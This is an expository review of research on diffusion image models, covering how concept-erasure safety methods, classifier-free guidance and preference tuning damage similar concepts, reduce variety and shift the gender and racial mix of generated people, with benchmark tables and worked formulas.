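Amara and colleagues created EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts chosen for their relationships to each other. These include concepts that look alike (cats and tigers), artists with similar styles, kinds of the same thing (goldfish and guppies), and pairs often mentioned together (sun and moon). The researchers applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, generated ten pictures for each prompt, and used CLIP to check whether each picture showed the concept in the prompt. One of the methods, Receler, uses small add-on "erasers" trained against disguised prompts.

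| Model | Erased object still recognised | Similar-looking objects recognised | Similar artists' styles recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% |

UCE appears to damage similar concepts the least, but it leaves the erased object recognisable in 42% of the pictures. The methods that erased more thoroughly reduced recognition of similar objects by about 20 percentage points. Damage to artists' styles was often greater, perhaps because styles overlap more than animals do.

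The figures may understate the problem, because Amara and colleagues excluded any concept that existing models consistently struggled to draw, and Bui and colleagues found that such concepts were the most fragile.

In one example from EraseBench, after MACE had erased "cat", a prompt for a neighbouring concept, a tiger on a rocky ledge with mountains and blue sky, produced parts of the scene but no animal. Amara and colleagues also describe misaligned body parts, cropped objects and distortions, and 11 people who compared pairs of pictures generally preferred the base model's. None of these failures looks like a return to a default, but the benchmark doesn't sort failures by what appeared instead, so it can't show how common each kind is.

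Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added similar animals, such as tigers and panthers, to the protected list one by one. Images of those animals improved but still had visible flaws, and cats gradually began to reappear. The worked example predicts this trade-off for very similar words.

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, confirmed on a larger scale that erasing a concept does the most damage to similar concepts. Erasing bicycles, for example, made it harder to generate motorbikes. Their benchmark covers 206 concepts, including objects, celebrities, art styles, logos and unsafe content, and uses 13 measures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew recognisable objects about 94% of the time. After ESD erased one object, that rate fell by 7 percentage points for randomly chosen objects and by 20 for the five most similar objects. The losses were 3 and 15 points for MACE, and 1 and 8.5 for UCE.

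Wei and colleagues also erased seven categories of unsafe content, such as violence and self-harm, and then asked for harmless things that look similar. The base model produced these 63% of the time, compared with 62% after UCE, 57% after MACE and 48% after ESD. The success rate for random everyday objects fell by no more than 3 percentage points with any of the three methods, so a developer who tested only those objects would conclude that the erasure had done almost no harm.

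Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, blame much of the damage on methods that don't separate a concept's identity from the visual structure it shares with other concepts. Erasing "cat" this way would remove fur, whiskers and four legs along with whatever makes something a cat. Their method, CARE, accounts for a small set of concepts to keep when it calculates which direction to remove. *OrthoEraser* (2026) similarly protects harmless features that tend to occur with the unwanted ones. According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), if example pictures are added to define the erased concept, the erasure may also suppress unrelated things that have the same shape or pose.

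### Attributes that lose their object

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six erasure methods on prompts that can specify an object's size, colour and material. Their benchmark, SEE, covers 79 everyday objects, with three options for each attribute. Each object has 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", for a total of 5,056. They generated four pictures per prompt and used CLIP and three vision-language models to check the results.

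About 92% of the time, the base model drew the concepts that erasure was supposed to preserve. After erasure, this fell to between 53% and 68%, depending on the method and the checker. UCE did best but still lost about 25 points, far more than in the other two benchmarks. One reason may be that SEE also erases combinations such as "blue couch", which leaves very similar concepts to preserve. After "blue couch" was erased, all the methods failed to draw a blue chair. The 92% is surprisingly high for an early version of Stable Diffusion on prompts with up to three attributes, so the checkers may be lenient. That would affect the scores both before and after erasure, and the fall between them is still large.

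Saha and colleagues then put an erased object and a preserved one in the same prompt, such as "a wooden bench and a bird", and checked whether the attribute ended up on the wrong object. The base model made this mistake in about 35% of its pictures, and the rate rose to between 52% and 62% after erasure. In one example, the edited model left out the bench and drew a wooden bird. In its attention map, which shows where each word affects the picture, "wooden" had moved from the bench to the bird.

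The image loses requested content, since the bench is missing and the bird is made of the wrong material. But a simple pull toward prototypes would have produced an ordinary bird, not a wooden one. The word "wooden" still affected the image although the bench was gone, and made it stranger.

### Erasing "nudity" works better on women than on men

To test how well each method removed nudity, Gong and colleagues generated one picture for each of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce unsafe images, then used a detector to count exposed female and male body parts. The methods they compared included Concept Ablation, which trains the model to treat a concept like a broader one, and Selective Amnesia, which retrains the model to forget the concept.

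| Model | Female body parts | Reduction | Male body parts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 204 | – | 56 | – |
| Concept Ablation | 7 | 97% | 19 | 66% |
| RECE | 8 | 96% | 10 | 82% |
| ESD | 15 | 93% | 13 | 77% |
| UCE | 37 | 82% | 27 | 52% |
| Selective Amnesia | 48 | 76% | 4 | 93% |

All the methods except Selective Amnesia removed a larger share of female nudity than of male nudity. Gong and colleagues attribute the difference to how the base model depicts "nudity". In 60 images generated from that single word, the detector found 89 female body parts and one male body part. Erasure based on the word therefore targets mainly images of women, and the model's prototype of the concept seems to determine what gets removed in this case.

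The male counts are small, and 46 of the base model's 56 male detections were bare chests, which many people wouldn't want a safety method to remove. But Concept Ablation left all ten detections of male genitals and UCE left eight, so bare chests don't fully explain the gap. Gong and colleagues' explanation would be easier to judge if they had also erased a phrase such as "nude man" and checked whether the imbalance reversed.

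SEE suggests that a concept's prototype isn't the only influence on what erasure removes. Models edited to erase "vehicle" still drew vehicles more than 90% of the time when prompts named particular kinds, such as cars, even though a car is presumably one of the first things a model draws for "vehicle". Erasure also seems to depend on how close the erased word's embedding is to the words in a later prompt.

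The spillover example raises another possibility that Gong and colleagues didn't test. If "woman" is closer to "nudity" than "man" is, a closed-form edit that erases "nudity" will change the output for "woman" more than the output for "man". The model might then draw women less well or less often when a harmless prompt doesn't specify a gender.

### Does erasure change the people a model draws by default?

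Wei and colleagues looked for such a change by comparing pictures from neutral prompts, such as "a person", with pictures from prompts that specify a man or a woman:

gender bias = similarity(neutral, man) − similarity(neutral, woman)

A positive score means the neutral pictures look more like the pictures of men. When similarity was measured with CLIP, the base model scored 0.005. After ESD the score was between 0.007 and 0.014, depending on the type of concept erased, and the other methods raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. Wei and colleagues also compared the neutral pictures with pictures of white, Black and Asian people. They write that ESD consistently increases ethnic bias, but their CLIP scores don't show this. The score for Black people fell from 0.031 to between 0.024 and 0.028, and the score for Asian people stayed at 0.021 or fell.

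These differences in similarity are tiny, and the main results have no margins of error. A reader also can't tell from a gender score of 0.014 how many of the people were men. Counting the men and women in a few hundred pictures from each prompt would answer the question more directly.

The same kind of edit can also make defaults more varied. Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to change the mix of men and women that Stable Diffusion draws for 35 professions. For a profession such as "doctor", they kept "doctor" in the target but added adjustable amounts of "male" and "female", which they corrected until the mix was close to even. The average deviation from an even split fell from 0.67 to 0.22, which for a single profession would mean going from about 84% of one gender to 61%. When they combined this edit with the erasure of artists' styles and nudity, the deviation was 0.27. Whether editing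 these layers narrows a model's defaults therefore depends on the target that the designers choose.

### Covering more of what a word means

In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that a single direction can't represent a broad concept. "Violence", for example, includes bloodshed, gunfights and riots, and they found that earlier methods mainly removed bloodshed, the most obvious kind. Their method represents each broad concept with 16 prototypes.

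To find them, they wrote 400 prompts that involve the concept and a matching version of each that leaves it out but keeps the rest of the scene. They generated four pictures from every prompt, converted the pictures to CLIP embeddings and subtracted the embeddings without the concept from those with it. A clustering program sorted the differences into 16 groups, and the average of each group became a prototype. The researchers then found a text embedding to match each one. When a new prompt is similar enough to one of the prototypes, the sampler steers away from the closest one, p, while following the prompt, c:

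prediction = ε(∅) + α[ε(c) − ε(∅)] − β[ε(p) − ε(∅)]

Here α sets the strength of ordinary guidance and β sets the strength of the push away from the prototype. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so if no prototype is close enough to trigger the push, the prompt produces the same picture as before.

On the same 4,703 prompts that Gong and colleagues used, a detector flagged 35.6% of the base model's pictures as inappropriate, compared with 5.2% for this method, 8.5% for RECE and 12.2% for ESD. The method improved on TRCE, the best earlier method, by only half a percentage point. Cai and colleagues recommend 16 prototypes as the best compromise. However, they also report that pictures matched their prompts less well at 16, and that the match largely recovered with 32 or more while the erasure remained effective.

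Their prototypes still come from the model's own pictures. If the model draws almost only women for "nudity", most of the 16 could be versions of a nude woman, unless the prompts ask for men. Cai and colleagues don't report results separately for women and men. They also don't test harmless concepts that closely resemble the unsafe ones, where the other benchmarks found the most damage. A prompt about a wrestling match or a stage fight could be close enough to a prototype of violence to trigger the push, which would steer the image away from part of what the user requested.

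## Why does stronger guidance make images more alike?

Cai and colleagues steer images away from violence by adding a term to guidance, the part of sampling that pushes an image toward its prompt. Ordinary guidance also acts on harmless prompts, and safety studies usually leave it on. Teotia and colleagues found that raising the guidance scale made a model follow prompts more closely but vary the unspecified details less.

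### What the guidance formula does

At each denoising step, the sampler combines the network's predictions for the prompt and for the null prompt:

v = γ·v(prompt) + (1 − γ)·v(null)

Each v is a long list of numbers that determines how the sampler changes the unfinished image. Suppose one of these numbers is 5 for the prompt and 2 for the null prompt. At γ = 1, the sampler uses 5. At γ = 3, it uses 3 × 5 − 2 × 2 = 11, which is three times as far from 2 as 5 is. Ho and Salimans write the formula with w = γ − 1, so their w = 2 matches γ = 3 here.

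In an idealised picture of guidance, the sampler produces a sharpened version of the model's normal output. The probability of each picture x becomes:

P_γ(x) ∝ P(x | prompt)^γ × P(x | null)^(1 − γ)

By Bayes' rule, this is the same as P(x | prompt) × P(prompt | x)^(γ − 1), where P(prompt | x) is the probability that an ideal classifier would match the picture to the prompt. Suppose two pictures of a dog are equally likely without guidance, and the classifier gives one 90% and the other 45%. At γ = 3, the first becomes (0.90/0.45)² = 4 times as likely as the second. Guidance therefore makes easily recognised dogs more common and dogs half hidden behind a sofa rarer. The erasure method ESD applies guidance in reverse, to make pictures that match a concept less likely.

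Ho and Salimans illustrate the effect of guidance with three classes of points on a plane. As guidance increases, the points in each class become more alike, gathering in a smaller area. They also move away from the other two classes, toward the side of their own class that is easiest to tell apart from the others. An easily recognised picture therefore isn't necessarily an average one.

### How guidance changes a 70/30 split

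For a detail with two options, and if the pictures differ in nothing else that matters, the formula reduces to odds:

guided odds = (prompt odds)^γ × (null odds)^(1 − γ)

As an invented example, suppose that without guidance a prompt produces 70% wooden tables and 30% metal ones, while the null prompt produces equal numbers of each. The odds of wood to metal are 70/30, or 2.33, for the prompt and 1 for the null prompt. At γ = 3, the guided odds are 2.33³, or about 12.7, so 7% of the tables are metal. At γ = 7.5, fewer than one table in 500 is metal.

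Guidance doesn't always favour the majority, however, because it exaggerates how the prompt differs from the null prompt. Suppose the null prompt produces 60% women and a prompt for some occupation produces 50%. The null odds are 60/40, or 1.5, and the prompt odds are 1. At γ = 4, the guided odds are 1.5⁻³, or about 0.30, so only 23% of the people are women. If the prompt had produced 55% women without guidance, guidance would reduce that majority to about 40%, because 55% is still below the null prompt's 60%.

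Guidance could magnify the side effects of a safety measure in the same way. Suppose the null prompt is evenly split, and a safety measure changes the unguided output for a prompt from 50% men to 52%. At γ = 7.5, the guided output would go from 50% men to about 65%. Researchers who compared the models with and without the measure only at that scale would find a large shift, even though the model itself had changed little.

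### Why real images don't follow the ideal formula

These percentages show the direction of the effect better than its size, because real sampling doesn't produce the sharpened distribution. The sampler applies guidance to noisy, unfinished images, and sharpening a mix after adding noise gives a different result from sharpening it first.

The table example shows the mismatch. Suppose that at some step the noise makes one table in four look like the other kind. The 70/30 split then looks like 60/40, and guidance at γ = 3 sharpens this to 77/23. But a final split of 93/7 corresponds to a mix of about 71/29 at this noise level. Guidance therefore targets the wrong mix at this step, and the final result depends on the mismatches at all the steps.

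*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study showing that two standard samplers, given the same guidance, produce different distributions, and that neither is the sharpened distribution. Another problem, as Ho and Salimans point out, is that nothing forces the network's two predictions to be consistent with each other, so the difference between them may not correspond to any real classifier.

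### Magnified features and a pull toward one image

Pfrommer and colleagues used a simplified model, published in November 2026, in which they could calculate the result of guidance exactly. In this model, pictures are points in space. Pictures from the null prompt form one round cloud (a Gaussian distribution), while pictures from the real prompt form several (a Gaussian mixture). For "a red fox", one cloud might hold foxes that face left and another foxes that face right. All the clouds have the same shape and spread, and the real prompt's clouds are all equally far from the centre of the null cloud. The researchers chose a single cloud for the null prompt because pictures generated without a prompt tend to be poor and lack clear structure.

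The model predicts that guidance moves every cloud γ times as far from the null centre, which magnifies the features that set the cloud apart. If the foxes were 2 units redder than the null average, they become 6 units redder at γ = 3. Guidance also multiplies the variance within each cloud by γ, which on its own would make the pictures more varied.

The other effect counteracts this. The sampler would produce these magnified clouds exactly if its starting noise were also stronger, with γ times the usual variance. But it starts from ordinary noise, so the pictures that need strong starting noise are too rare. The probability of each picture therefore has to be multiplied by a correction:

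W = γ^(n/2) × exp(−(γ − 1)/(2γ) × ‖z‖²)

Here z is the starting noise that produces the image, ‖z‖ is the size of z, and n is the number of values in z. W is largest when z = 0, so guidance concentrates the output around the image produced from zero noise, which is a form of mode collapse.

The formulas also give a different result for the 70/30 split, though Pfrommer and colleagues don't work out this case. In one dimension, with two well-separated clouds on opposite sides of the null centre, the smaller cloud's share is Φ(√γ × Φ⁻¹(0.3)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That share is 18% at γ = 3 and 3.5% at γ = 12, compared with 7% and 0.004% under the sharpened distribution, so the minority disappears much more slowly in this model.

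Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that the collapse has a limit. However high γ is, W never becomes narrower than a normal distribution with the same spread as one of the original clouds, so the pictures can't all become copies of a single image. But the clouds still move apart as γ rises, and in the calculation above the share of the smaller cloud, the minority, still falls toward zero.

### Tests on real image models

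To test the model, Pfrommer and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures per prompt at each of several guidance scales, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B and models they had trained themselves, and sorted the pictures into clusters. Stronger guidance moved each cluster in the predicted direction but had no net effect in random directions. The distribution of pictures within clusters also leaned back toward the centre, as the correction W implies.

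In a second test, on FLUX-Klein-9B, the researchers checked whether the output moves toward the zero-noise image. Starting from exactly zero produced flat or striped pictures, because the network had never been trained on such an input. They instead removed the coarse patterns from ordinary noise and kept the fine grain, which produced pictures with a standard, centred composition.

They then tried 54 prompts that could produce two kinds of picture, such as an animal facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. They kept the 29 for which both kinds were reasonably common without guidance. For each prompt, they generated 512 pictures at every guidance scale from the same set of starting noises, and a vision-language model labelled them. As γ rose from 1 to 12, the kind of picture that the near-zero noise produced became more common, but the other kind didn't disappear.

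This supports the prediction but doesn't show how large the effect usually is, because the main results cover only the five evenly split prompts with the largest increases. The way the researchers identified the zero-noise image is also a problem. They generated eight pictures from near-zero noise at γ = 12 and required all eight to show the same kind. If guidance had already made one kind dominant at that scale, eight pictures from ordinary noise would often agree too. Running the same check on pictures from ordinary noise would show whether zero noise has any special role.

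Pfrommer and colleagues call the zero-noise image "prototypical" because of how the sampler made it. It may well also be a good example of a fox, but the tests didn't measure how good an example people thought it was.

### When the variety disappears

Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, use a similar model, with one cloud for the null prompt and several for the real one, to work out when guidance reduces variety. They divide sampling into three stages:

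- Early on, the noise hides everything except the average of the prompt's pictures. If 70% of the tables are wooden, this average is closer to the wooden ones. Guidance pulls every image toward an exaggerated version of the average.
- In the middle, the images separate into kinds. Guidance speeds this up but doesn't change which positions lead to a metal table. Few images are still in those positions, however, because of the early shift.
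- Near the end, guidance pulls images of the same kind closer together, which removes differences in texture and other fine detail.

The early shift may also explain why the zero-noise image matters in the other model. An image that starts from zero has no random noise to push it toward a particular group, so it moves in the direction of the average, which is toward the larger group when the groups are unequal.

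The two accounts disagree about fine detail. In Pfrommer and colleagues' model, two images that start from similar noise never end up closer together than they began. Jin and colleagues predict that such images do move closer together, and that guidance strengthens the effect. The difference comes from an assumption about the null prompt. Jin and colleagues give its cloud a wider spread than the prompt's clouds, whereas Pfrommer and colleagues give all the clouds the same spread, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The null prompt covers pictures of anything, which should vary more than pictures of foxes that face left, so Jin and colleagues' three-stage account is probably the better guide to fine detail.

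Jin and colleagues illustrate the early stage with the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean". When guidance was strong throughout, or only at the beginning, most of the bathrooms had large windows and cool colours. When guidance was weak at the beginning, the layouts and colours varied more. For the late stage, they made small random changes to a half-finished picture of a futuristic city and completed it several times. The average squared difference between the finished pictures was 0.0103 with weak guidance at the end and 0.0025 with strong guidance. Each demonstration uses only one prompt, but both fit the theory. They also fit Yamamoto and colleagues' finding that layout is readable in the network's activity earlier than texture is.

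### Changing the guidance scale during sampling

If strong guidance does most of its harm in the early and late steps, a sampler could use it only in the middle. Jin and colleagues tested a schedule in which guidance rises steadily, peaks halfway and then falls. They compared it with constant guidance and with two existing schedules that are also strongest in the middle. The table shows their results at a nominal guidance scale of 9. ImageReward is a model's prediction of how much people would like a picture.

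| Schedule | Diversity, 10 steps | ImageReward, 10 steps | Diversity, 20 steps | ImageReward, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.081 | 0.223 | 1.201 | 0.820 |
| Rising and falling | 1.223 | 0.932 | 1.231 | 1.049 |
| Interval | 1.160 | 0.723 | 1.202 | 0.863 |
| β-CFG | 1.242 | 0.790 | 1.239 | 1.024 |

Some of this improvement could come from using less guidance overall. But at 10 steps, the rising and falling schedule at scales of 5, 7 and 9 beat both the best diversity (1.105) and the best ImageReward (0.894) that constant guidance achieved at any scale from 3 to 9, and those two results came from different scales. The gain in diversity shrinks from 0.142 at 10 steps to 0.030 at 20, so it may be small for models that use 28 or 50 steps.

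The diversity scores don't entirely support the theory. With constant guidance at 10 steps, diversity rose from 1.066 to 1.105 as the scale went from 3 to 7, and fell only at 9. One of the paper's tables marks lower diversity scores as better and the other marks higher ones. Higher is better in the text, so the first table is probably mislabelled.

A schedule can help only when the sampler applies guidance at each step. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that developers routinely train new networks to reproduce guided output directly. Such a network would also learn any skew that guidance introduced.

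### Separating guidance from the model's own bias

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured how guidance changes the mix of people in generated pictures. They divide a model's total bias into two parts:

total bias = (share at this scale − share at the reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target share)

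The first part is guidance bias and the second is model bias. Suppose the target is 50% women, and a model produces 40% at γ = 1 and 25% at γ = 5. With γ = 1 as the reference, the total bias at γ = 5 is −25 percentage points, of which guidance contributes −15 and the model −10.

Kim and colleagues trained a small model on coloured digits to show that guidance sets the direction of the change. The digits stood for occupations and the colours for genders, and between 20% and 80% of the examples of each digit were red. Without guidance, the model's output stayed within about two percentage points of these shares. The researchers then guided the same model with two classifiers, one trained on the original data and the other on data with the colours reversed. The two classifiers pushed the colour mix in opposite directions. About two thirds of the change under ordinary guidance happened between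 the two lowest guidance scales they tested.

They next generated pictures of faces for 33 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2. On FLUX.2, the share of women pictured in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between guidance scales of 1 and 5. These pictures all came from the same model, so the figure measures the effect of guidance alone.

Comparing low and high guidance scales for 25 of the occupations gave a result much like the second worked example. On FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the share of men in 96% of the cases where men are the majority in the US workforce, but increased the share of women in only 40% of the cases where women are the majority. Images of occupations above 63% women tended to show more women as guidance increased, and images of occupations below that level tended to show fewer. On Stable Diffusion 3,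 the turning point was 61%.

In the idealised formula, the turning point equals the null prompt's mix, because guidance exaggerates the difference between the prompt's mix and the null prompt's, and at that point there is no difference. Kim and colleagues therefore infer that the null prompts of both models lean female. When they made the null prompts more male, the turning points moved to 50% on FLUX.2 and 52% on Stable Diffusion 3. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't explain why the null prompts lean female. One suggestion is that developers tried to rebalance the training data. If so, adding more women to the data overall could have made guided pictures of engineers more male.

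The changes are harder to predict with more than two groups. With four racial groups on Stable Diffusion 3, guidance sometimes increased the majority's share and sometimes reduced it. For "photographer", two groups' shares increased at once.

### Balanced models don't stay balanced

Researchers who adjust a model to draw equal numbers of men and women usually make the adjustment at one guidance scale. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 adjusted at a scale of 7.5. One was adjusted with UCE, the weight edit that Gandikota and colleagues applied to professions, and the other with fine-tuning. Between scales of 2.5 and 12.5, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 13.2 percentage points with UCE and 19.3 with fine-tuning.

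Adjusting a separate model for each scale didn't solve the problem. For UCE, it slightly reduced the average bias but increased the variation between scales to 30.6 points, because the separate models were biased in different directions. Fine-tuning one model at randomly chosen scales reduced the variation from 19.3 to 12.0 points but raised the average bias from 14.1 to 16.5.

The same problem could affect safety methods. A method that leaves a model's defaults unchanged at γ = 7.5 may still change them at another guidance scale, and users can often choose the scale.

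### Changing the null prompt

Kim and colleagues' own remedy, StayFair, leaves the model alone and changes the null prompt. It shifts the null prompt's text embedding E along the direction between two opposite words:

new null embedding = E(null) + α × [E(male) − E(female)] / ‖E(male) − E(female)‖

Guidance pushes away from the null prompt, so a more male null prompt makes the pictures less male. The right α depends on the prompt. In the table example, an evenly split null prompt turned a 70/30 mix into 93/7, and only a null prompt with a 70/30 split would have kept the mix unchanged. StayFair searches for the α that gives roughly the same mix at the lowest and highest guidance scales.

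The next table gives the largest deviation from an even split at any of the five scales tested, averaged over the occupations.

| Model | Scales | Ordinary guidance | StayFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.5–12.5 | 32.5 points | 30.8 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.5–7.5 | 43.0 points | 36.6 points |
| FLUX.2 | 1.0–5.0 | 44.3 points | 36.0 points |

On FLUX.2, StayFair also reduced the variation between scales from 15.9 to 8.4 points, and the CLIP score hardly changed. But a deviation of 36 points still means that 86% of the people in a typical occupation are of one gender. Most of the imbalance comes from the model's own bias, which StayFair isn't designed to remove. The small improvement for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is probably due to the choice of scales, since guidance has most of its effect at scales below 2.5.

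StayFair also reduced the variation in the two adjusted models, to 7.6 points for UCE and 9.4 for fine-tuning. The search requires many test pictures for each prompt. A quicker version, which estimates α from ten pictures, reduced the variation on Stable Diffusion 3 from 9.9 to 8.6 points, while the full search reduced it to 7.8.

If changing the null prompt can alter the people in every guided picture, a safety method could alter them by accident. Stable Diffusion draws mostly women for "nudity", so erasing nudity might also remove some women from the null prompt's pictures. Guidance would then push ordinary prompts toward women, even if the model's unguided output for those prompts stayed the same. Researchers could test this by counting men and women in the null prompt's pictures before and after the erasure.

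### Steering away from unsafe content

Some safety methods change the guidance formula. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) adds a term to ordinary guidance that pushes images away from unsafe content. Newer methods, such as *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), also guide sampling toward safe images without retraining the model.

Safe Latent Diffusion makes a third prediction at each step, ε(S), for a list of unsafe concepts that includes hate, violence, nudity and weapons. With p for the user's prompt and ∅ for the null prompt, the combined prediction is:

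prediction = ε(∅) + γ × [ε(p) − ε(∅) − μ × (ε(S) − ε(∅))]

The method sets μ separately for each number in the prediction. If ε(p) − ε(S) is below a small threshold λ, μ = s × |ε(p) − ε(S)|, up to a maximum of 1. Otherwise μ = 0. (The formula for μ is printed in the paper with "max", but should have "min" to match the paper's explanation.) Recommended values of s range from 100 to 3,000, so even a small difference usually brings μ to 1.

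Suppose one number in the model's prediction is 0.20 for the null prompt, 0.50 for the user's prompt and 0.51 for the unsafe concepts, with γ = 7.5. Ordinary guidance gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.30 = 2.45. With μ = 1, Safe Latent Diffusion gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.50 − 0.51) = 0.125, which is close to the null prediction. The prompt loses nearly all its influence where its prediction is almost the same as the one for the unsafe concepts.

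That is what the method should do for a violent prompt, but it can also affect harmless prompts, because the threshold doesn't test whether a prompt is unsafe. Any number that is lower for the prompt than for the unsafe concepts passes the threshold, however large the gap. To limit the changes, the method starts pushing only after a few steps, which helps preserve the composition. It also uses momentum, so a push in the same direction gets stronger over several steps. Schramowski and colleagues offer four strengths and report no adverse effect on image quality or on how well the images match their prompts.

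The push can also improve a harmful default. Schramowski and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the names of 50 countries, each followed by the word "body", and generated 100 pictures per country. More than 75% of the pictures for Japan showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35%. They used the method's "strong" setting to counteract this bias.

### Does the strongest setting reduce variety?

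Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) report in *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions* that the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion makes pictures much less varied. They generated pictures from three starting noises for each of the unsafe prompts that Gong and colleagues used for erasure. Grouped by visual similarity, the Safe Latent Diffusion pictures formed three clear clusters, which Vice and colleagues link to the three starting noises. FID fell from 46.5 to 38.3 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 45.4 to 34.8 on version 2.1. They interpret such a sharp drop as a sign of mode collapse, not of better pictures.

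The clusters suggest a loss other than lower default variety. If pictures with the same starting noise look alike even when their prompts differ, the prompts have lost much of their influence. The formula predicts this, since a strong push can cancel the prompt and leave little more than the null prediction and the noise. Three pictures per prompt are too few to measure default variety.

FID only weakly supports either interpretation. SafeCLIP, the fine-tuned text encoder, produced similar clusters, but its FID was almost the same as the base model's on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and higher on version 2.1. Vice and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, which did better on their measure of clustering.

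Most importantly, they used prompts that tend to produce unsafe images, where a safety method is supposed to override part of the request, so the results don't show what the maximum setting does to an ordinary prompt like "a table in a living room". The weaker settings may have milder side effects and still prevent many unsafe images. In figures that Vice and colleagues collected for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of unsafe images fell from 48.9% to 25.6% with the weak setting, 17.7% with the medium one and 13.5% with the strong one.

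## How much of the sameness comes from preference tuning?

Developers often tune image models for both human preference and safety before release. Someone who keeps getting the same polished picture can't tell which kind of tuning is responsible, if either is. But experiments with preference tuning alone show that it can greatly reduce variety, and the mathematics behind it suggests when safety tuning would do the same.

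### Why chasing a score narrows the output

Preference tuning often relies on a reward model, a program that scores a picture for a given prompt. Three common ones, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, learned from people's judgments of generated pictures. Training then raises the image model's average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, give the ideal result for each picture x with score r(x):

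P_tuned(x) ∝ P_original(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

Suppose a model makes 90% of its tables wooden and 10% glass, and the reward model scores every wooden table 0.8 and every glass one 0.7. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of wood by exp(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7, so 4% of the tables are glass. With β = 0.02, the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148, and fewer than one table in 1,000 is glass. As β approaches zero, the model produces only the single highest-scoring picture, if there is one.

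If the scores were reversed, the share of glass tables would rise to 23% with β = 0.1 and 94% with β = 0.02. Preference tuning therefore pulls a model toward whatever the reward model scores highest, which may not be its old default.

Training can also make a loss of variety hard to reverse. The model learns from pictures it has just generated, so once it stops generating glass tables, the penalty has none to act on and can't bring them back.

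### Do people prefer what is familiar?

If raters tend to favour familiar things, the reward will usually favour the default. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias and argue that it helps explain why tuned language models repeat themselves. They write the reward as:

r(x) = true quality + α × log P_original(x) + noise

Here α measures how much raters favour an answer simply because the original model finds it probable. Putting this reward into the tuning formula raises the original probabilities to a power:

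P_tuned(x) ∝ P_original(x)^γ × exp(true quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose three equally good options have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and α equals β, so the power is 2. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives new shares of about 78%, 20% and 2%. The most common option gains share even though it is no better than the others, much as it can under strong guidance.

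The evidence for α comes from text. *Verbalized Sampling* used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 or 0.65 ± 0.07, depending on which language model supplied the probabilities.

That is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but familiarity may not be the reason. Of two equally correct answers, the clearer one may also be more probable. The estimates also use probability per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the tuning formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so dividing the estimates by β doesn't directly give γ.

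Repeating the test on images would require a different measure of typicality. Karczewski and colleagues found that the images with the highest probability density are cartoon-like or blurry, and raters are unlikely to favour those. Researchers could show people two images of similar quality that fit the prompt equally well, one of a wooden table and one of a glass table, and check whether they choose the wooden default more than half the time.

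The available figures from image preference data don't establish that raters favor pictures of White people. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) reports that White people appeared in 43% of the preferred pictures in one dataset and 40% in another, more than any other group. These shares would indicate a preference only if White people appeared in a smaller share of all the pictures raters could choose from.

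### What image reward models prefer

Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) tested the reward models more directly in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, using pairs of pictures in which the more typical one was wrong. In one example, the prompt describes a bird on a rock with a tree stump behind it. The correct picture shows a penguin, and the wrong one shows a robin with the stump in front.

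The next table shows how often each scorer gave the correct picture the higher score in 900 pairs. The third group of pairs tests social associations, such as those between nationality and wealth.

| Scorer | Animals | Objects | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 82% | 86% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 62% | 48% |
| PickScore | 32% | 31% | 34% |
| HPSv2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |

A reward model whose scores didn't depend on the tree stump or the kind of bird would be right about half the time. PickScore and HPSv2 did much worse, so something about the more typical pictures raised their scores. That may not always have been typicality. One pair contrasts a cockroach with a cat, and a reward model trained on people's tastes might score the cat higher because it is more appealing. The human result doesn't rule out typicality bias in raters, because Roy and colleagues asked people only which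 picture matched the prompt better, while the choices used to train a reward model can also reflect which picture people like.

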